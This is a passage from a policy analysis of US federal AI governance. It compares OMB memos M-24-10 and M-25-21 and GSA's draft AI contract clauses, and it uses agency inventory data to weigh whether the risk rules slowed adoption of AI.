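In March 2026 GSA proposed a standard clause that contracting officers "must insert" in contracts for AI, set out in its draft *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The government would own the data it put in and any custom developments, and could use the AI for "any lawful" purpose. Trade groups warned that this could allow misuse, according to Nextgov's *Trade and industry groups warn of risks in GSA’s draft AI procurement* (2026). In June GSA proposed a narrower clause for large language models that scaled back the broad right of use, according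 to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

Two searches found no comment from the Center or ITIF on the March draft. A compulsory clause would give every contract the same definitions, which a voluntary menu might never do. But it would also let the government set terms that some vendors would refuse, which could shrink the pool of suppliers that Omaar hoped standard terms would enlarge.

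## The 2025 replacement memo and the evidence on adoption

M-24-10 stayed in force for just over a year. President Trump ordered a revision in January 2025, and OMB responded with M-25-21, dated 3 April and released on 7 April, according to the consultancy ML Strategies (2025).

The replacement, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), is more favorable to AI but keeps the same basic procedure. Agencies identify their riskier uses of AI, complete minimum practices for them, and stop using any AI that does not comply. Chief AI Officers, governance boards and public inventories also remain. The memo still does not cover national security systems or require intelligence agencies to follow the minimum practices.

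### A single category and a narrower presumption

OMB merged rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into one category, high-impact AI. It covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on any of these:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy;
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes;
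- access to critical government resources or services;
- human health and safety;
- critical infrastructure or public safety;
- strategic assets, such as valuable property and classified information.

This is close to the old definition for rights but harder to meet for safety. M-24-10 covered AI that could significantly affect safety, while the new definition requires a significant effect and leaves out the climate and the environment.

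OMB kept the presumption but changed what triggers it. Under M-24-10, it applied if AI controlled or significantly influenced the outcome of a listed activity, whereas under M-25-21 it applies only if the AI is a principal basis for the agency's decision or action. The list and the definition now use the same test, which removes the mismatch SIIA complained about in 2023. But the presumption is much weaker, because before it applies, an agency has to settle the most disputed point, which is how much the AI matters to the decision.

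The examiners described earlier read every veteran's application in full and use an AI summary only to navigate the file. Under M-24-10, the presumption could cover that summary, and only the Chief AI Officer could lift it. Under M-25-21, the summary is outside the presumption from the start if it is not a principal basis for the decision. Little changes for examiners who decide from the summary alone, because benefits decisions are still on the list.

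The list went from 28 purposes to 15 categories, but OMB combined many entries, so the change is smaller than those numbers suggest. Law enforcement, immigration, medical care, federal hiring and benefits remain. FedScoop's *Trump White House releases guidance for AI use, acquisition in government* noted that the new list omits election integrity and copying someone's voice or likeness without consent. Tenant screening and home valuation no longer have entries of their own. As before, the list is not exhaustive.

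The 2025 memo also makes it easier to remove a listed use from the category. M-24-10 reserved that decision for the Chief AI Officer, who had to report it to OMB. Now another official can make it and notify the officer in writing, and OMB can request the reasoning. Agencies must still publish a summary. The change addresses the Stanford signatories' worry that nervous officers would leave the presumption in place, but it also makes it easier for an office that wants a tool to decide that the tool is harmless.

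### Which practices survived

M-25-21 has seven minimum practices, which apply to all high-impact AI. Most have a counterpart in M-24-10:

| Subject | M-24-10 | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | In conditions as close as possible to real use | Must reflect expected real-world outcomes |
| Impact assessment | Required | Required, with a cost analysis and the signature of whoever accepts the risk |
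| Independent review | By an office with no direct part in development | By a reviewer in the agency who took no part in development |
| Human review of risks | At least once a year | Periodic, where feasible |
| Disparities between groups | Test for them and reduce harmful ones | Plan to mitigate expected harms such as unlawful discrimination |
| Notice to the public | Required, including notice of adverse decisions | Not among the practices |
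| Opting out | Where practicable | Only in pilots, when possible |
| Contesting a decision | Human consideration where practicable | Human review and appeal when appropriate |
| Consultation | Affected communities | A way for users and the public to give feedback, where appropriate |

OMB kept the requirements for testing and independent review, which SIIA had called expensive. It cut most from the duties the Stanford letter had criticised most, those that had applied only to rights-impacting AI. For example, it dropped the general opt-out, so agencies no longer have to consider letting people choose a human to read their zip codes.

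OMB also addressed the signatories' complaint that the draft did not compare a model with the process it would replace. An impact assessment must now compare the AI's benefits with existing processes and cover the effects of "using or not using AI". A model that halves one group's rate of wrongful rejections would do well in that comparison even if a smaller gap between groups remained. But M-25-21 does not expressly require the test that would reveal the gap.

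The 2025 memo adds an exemption from the practices for pilots that are limited in scale and duration and that the Chief AI Officer certifies. People should be able to opt in or out when possible, and the agency still applies the practices where practicable. OMB set no maximum size or length for pilots, so a large agency could run a substantial trial.

In other respects, OMB kept what the trade associations had objected to. It reminded agencies that risk management should be proportionate to risk, but every high-impact use still starts with the same practices, and human oversight of a decision does not automatically exempt the AI behind it.

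M-25-21 did not change the test for waivers. Its "unacceptable impediment" ground uses the same words as M-24-10, although Clara Langevin's *Who Governs Government AI?* (2026) describes it as more permissive than the Biden rule. OMB did give agencies more time to document the practices or stop using the AI. Their original deadline had passed on 1 December 2024, and M-25-21 gave them until 3 April 2026.

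### Reactions to the memo

The White House presented the two 2025 memos as a remedy for slow adoption. Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer said agencies had fallen behind "largely due to unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) criticised the previous administration's "risk-averse approach" and promised not to create new layers of approval. Neither document gives figures or names a project that M-24-10 delayed. Barbaccia also blamed procurement, so even by his account M-24-10 could be only part of the cause.

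Other readers saw little change. Brookings found the continuity between the old and new memos "more striking than the change" and thought agencies' earlier investments in oversight would keep their value. CDT's Quinn Anex-Ries told FedScoop that the core requirements survived "on paper", but he was less sure that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting group, would follow them.

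Langevin, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, put more weight on what the new memo removed. She saw a shift from preventing discrimination to offering appeals after the harm. She also expected protection to become uneven, because agencies now have more freedom to design their own procedures and small ones may lack the staff to do this well. Goodman (2025), in *Accelerating AI in the US Government*, wrote that the purchasing memo, M-25-22, "all but erases" its predecessor.

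The disagreement over M-25-21 is partly about which duties matter. The memo changed little about agencies' internal procedures, which supports Brookings's view. Most of the protections it removed were for people outside the agencies, whom agencies no longer have to notify when AI leads to a decision against them.

The Center responded the week after the memos came out with *Three Steps Trump Should Take to Advance Government AI Adoption* (Omaar, 2025). Omaar summarised the administration's aims as faster innovation, less red tape and scaling what works. She did not mention M-24-10, the presumptions or the minimum practices. She complained that agencies did not know what they wanted from AI. She argued that telling them to buy AI that "works well" was like telling a cycling team to buy the best bike without asking whether it would race on a road or a mountain.

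She asked the White House to make each agency define the performance it needs, fund research into which technical features produce that performance, and protect NIST's ability to develop tests. Budget cuts were threatening NIST at the time. The Center therefore attributed slow adoption to a lack of technical groundwork, and part of its remedy was better testing.

### What the inventories can show

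Each year agencies list their uses of AI in a public inventory, which OMB then consolidates. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) compares three years of these lists:

| Inventory | Memo in force | Uses reported | Classed as risky | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | None | 710 | No comparable figure | – |
| 2024 | M-24-10 | About 2,133 | 351 rights-impacting or safety-impacting | 16.5% |
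| 2025 | M-25-21 | 3,611 | 445 high-impact | 12.3% |

Some outlets reported a larger rise for 2025. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) put it at 105%, measured from a 2024 total of 1,757, which was apparently an earlier count. The rise is 69% when measured from the fuller 2024 total of about 2,133, which ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* also uses.

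Reported uses tripled between the 2023 and 2024 inventories. That is hard to reconcile with ITI's warning that the rules would make it difficult or impossible for agencies to adopt AI, although ITI was writing about the broader draft. Complying with M-24-10 may still have taken agencies time, and adoption might have grown faster without it.

The counts are also a poor measure of adoption. NASA's count rose from 18 uses to 425, mostly because the agency had started reporting its research and development uses, its spokeswoman told FedScoop (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). Without NASA, the 2025 rise is about 51%. The total also includes retired projects and others still in development. Only 1,818 of the 3,611 uses were in operation or on trial, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

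Other reporting rules lowered the count. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) allowed agencies to report twenty common uses collectively, including drafting documents, generating code and summarising long reports, unless a use was high-impact. OMB's Eric Ueland said, according to FedScoop, that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. Even a chatbot available to that many employees may add little to the count.

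Models also improved between the inventories, and in 2025 several leading AI companies offered theirs to agencies for $1 or less for a year, so agencies would probably have used more AI under either memo.

There is no good comparison group, because M-24-10 applied to almost every civilian agency at once, and the intelligence agencies, which did not have to follow its practices, do not publish inventories. The inventories also do not show how long compliance took. In 2025, OMB asked whether an agency had completed an impact assessment, but not when it started or finished.

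A rough substitute is to compare uses that were subject to the practices with the rest. Between the 2024 and 2025 inventories, the risky categories grew by 27%, while other uses grew by 78%, or about 55% if NASA is excluded. Burdensome practices could explain the slower growth in the risky categories, but most of the growth in both groups came after OMB had loosened the rules. OMB had also changed which uses counted as risky.

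### Relabelling, waivers and the missed deadline

Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had classed as rights-impacting or safety-impacting, 175 became high-impact and 32 did not. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement tools at the Department of Justice, including some that sort threats for FBI field offices. Eight uses that had been in neither category became high-impact.

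Agencies also reported 110 uses that were presumed high-impact but determined not to be. Counting them as high-impact would raise the high-impact share from 12.3% to about 15%, close to the 2024 figure. Much of the apparent decline in risky uses may therefore come from how agencies classified them.

Many agencies justified these determinations by saying the AI was not a principal basis for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings study, told FedScoop that this test was "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler said it was often hard to apply, and that it would be easier to ask whether the AI was part of the decision-making process. M-24-10, to which Friedler contributed, also used "principal basis" in its definitions. Her alternative would be clearer, but it would revive the complaint that the rules covered tools with little influence.

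Agencies applied the test inconsistently. Within the Department of Homeland Security, Immigration and Customs Enforcement removed uses from the high-impact category when the AI was not a principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection kept the label on uses whose output, it said, was not the sole basis for a decision.

Waivers have been much rarer. For *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump*, FedScoop examined about 20 compliance plans from 2025 and found no agency that said it had granted one. In April 2026 FedScoop found a single waiver in use, at the Department of Energy, for a tool that searches documents for lessons learned at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department had waived independent review even though it classed the tool as not high-impact. Searches found no published count of the extensions OMB granted under M-24-10.

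So far, officers have granted few waivers, as the Stanford signatories predicted. But agencies have been willing to decide that a listed use is not high-impact, which also exempts it from the requirements. The civil liberties groups concentrated on waivers and may have underestimated how much would depend on classification.

Compliance was incomplete at the new deadline. According to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the required information for its 90 deployed high-impact uses. It withdrew four others from deployment, either retiring them or moving them to an earlier stage. The Department of Energy reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory as not high-impact. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had posted no update.

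Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required risk information, though its data may not reflect updates that agencies posted around the deadline. Missing information also does not prove that an agency skipped a required practice. But if many agencies kept using AI without completing the practices, the rules cannot have delayed those uses by much. The rules could still have discouraged projects that never reached an inventory.

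The four withdrawals at Veterans Affairs are the closest thing here to a direct effect on adoption. They happened under M-25-21, and they could equally be examples of the rules working as intended.

### Other causes of delay

Agencies themselves mostly cite other obstacles. FedScoop reported that their 2025 compliance plans, much like the 2024 plans, cited poor data, inadequate computing infrastructure, a shortage of AI skills and limited resources. The Department of Energy repeated its complaint that staff could not get the latest tools because the services were waiting for FedRAMP security approval. If the minimum practices had been the main obstacle, these lists should have changed more after OMB loosened the practices. This is only modest evidence, because agencies were writing for the office that set the rules, and OMB had kept most of the practices.

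Staffing is a better-documented problem. Brookings counted more than 56,000 federal advertisements for technical jobs since 2016, and just under 3% of them mentioned AI skills. AI-related advertisements reached 318 in 2024, during the Biden administration's hiring drive, and then fell as the Trump administration cut the workforce. Some of the new specialists were probably still on probation, so they were easier to dismiss. Mahmood (2026), in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, also blames pay caps and slow hiring. He was writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, so this diagnosis has support across party lines.

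Older rules on purchasing, budgets and paperwork also take time. Officials told GAO in 2026 that they had trouble defining requirements and contract terms. According to Brookings, agencies start planning their budgets a year and a half before the money becomes available, and by then a better model may have replaced the one they planned to buy. If an agency wants to survey the public about a tool, approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act can take six to nine months. M-24-10 may have added to that delay by requiring consultation, but it did not create the approval process.

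Risk aversion is the cause closest to the original objection. Wirtschafter interviewed current and former technologists from eight agencies, and several who had expanded successful pilots said they had needed a supervisor's explicit permission to experiment. This supports the Stanford signatories' view that officials are cautious, but she describes the caution as a long-standing feature of government. Her interviews also suggest that White House directives under both Biden and Trump helped by giving technologists cover to try new tools.
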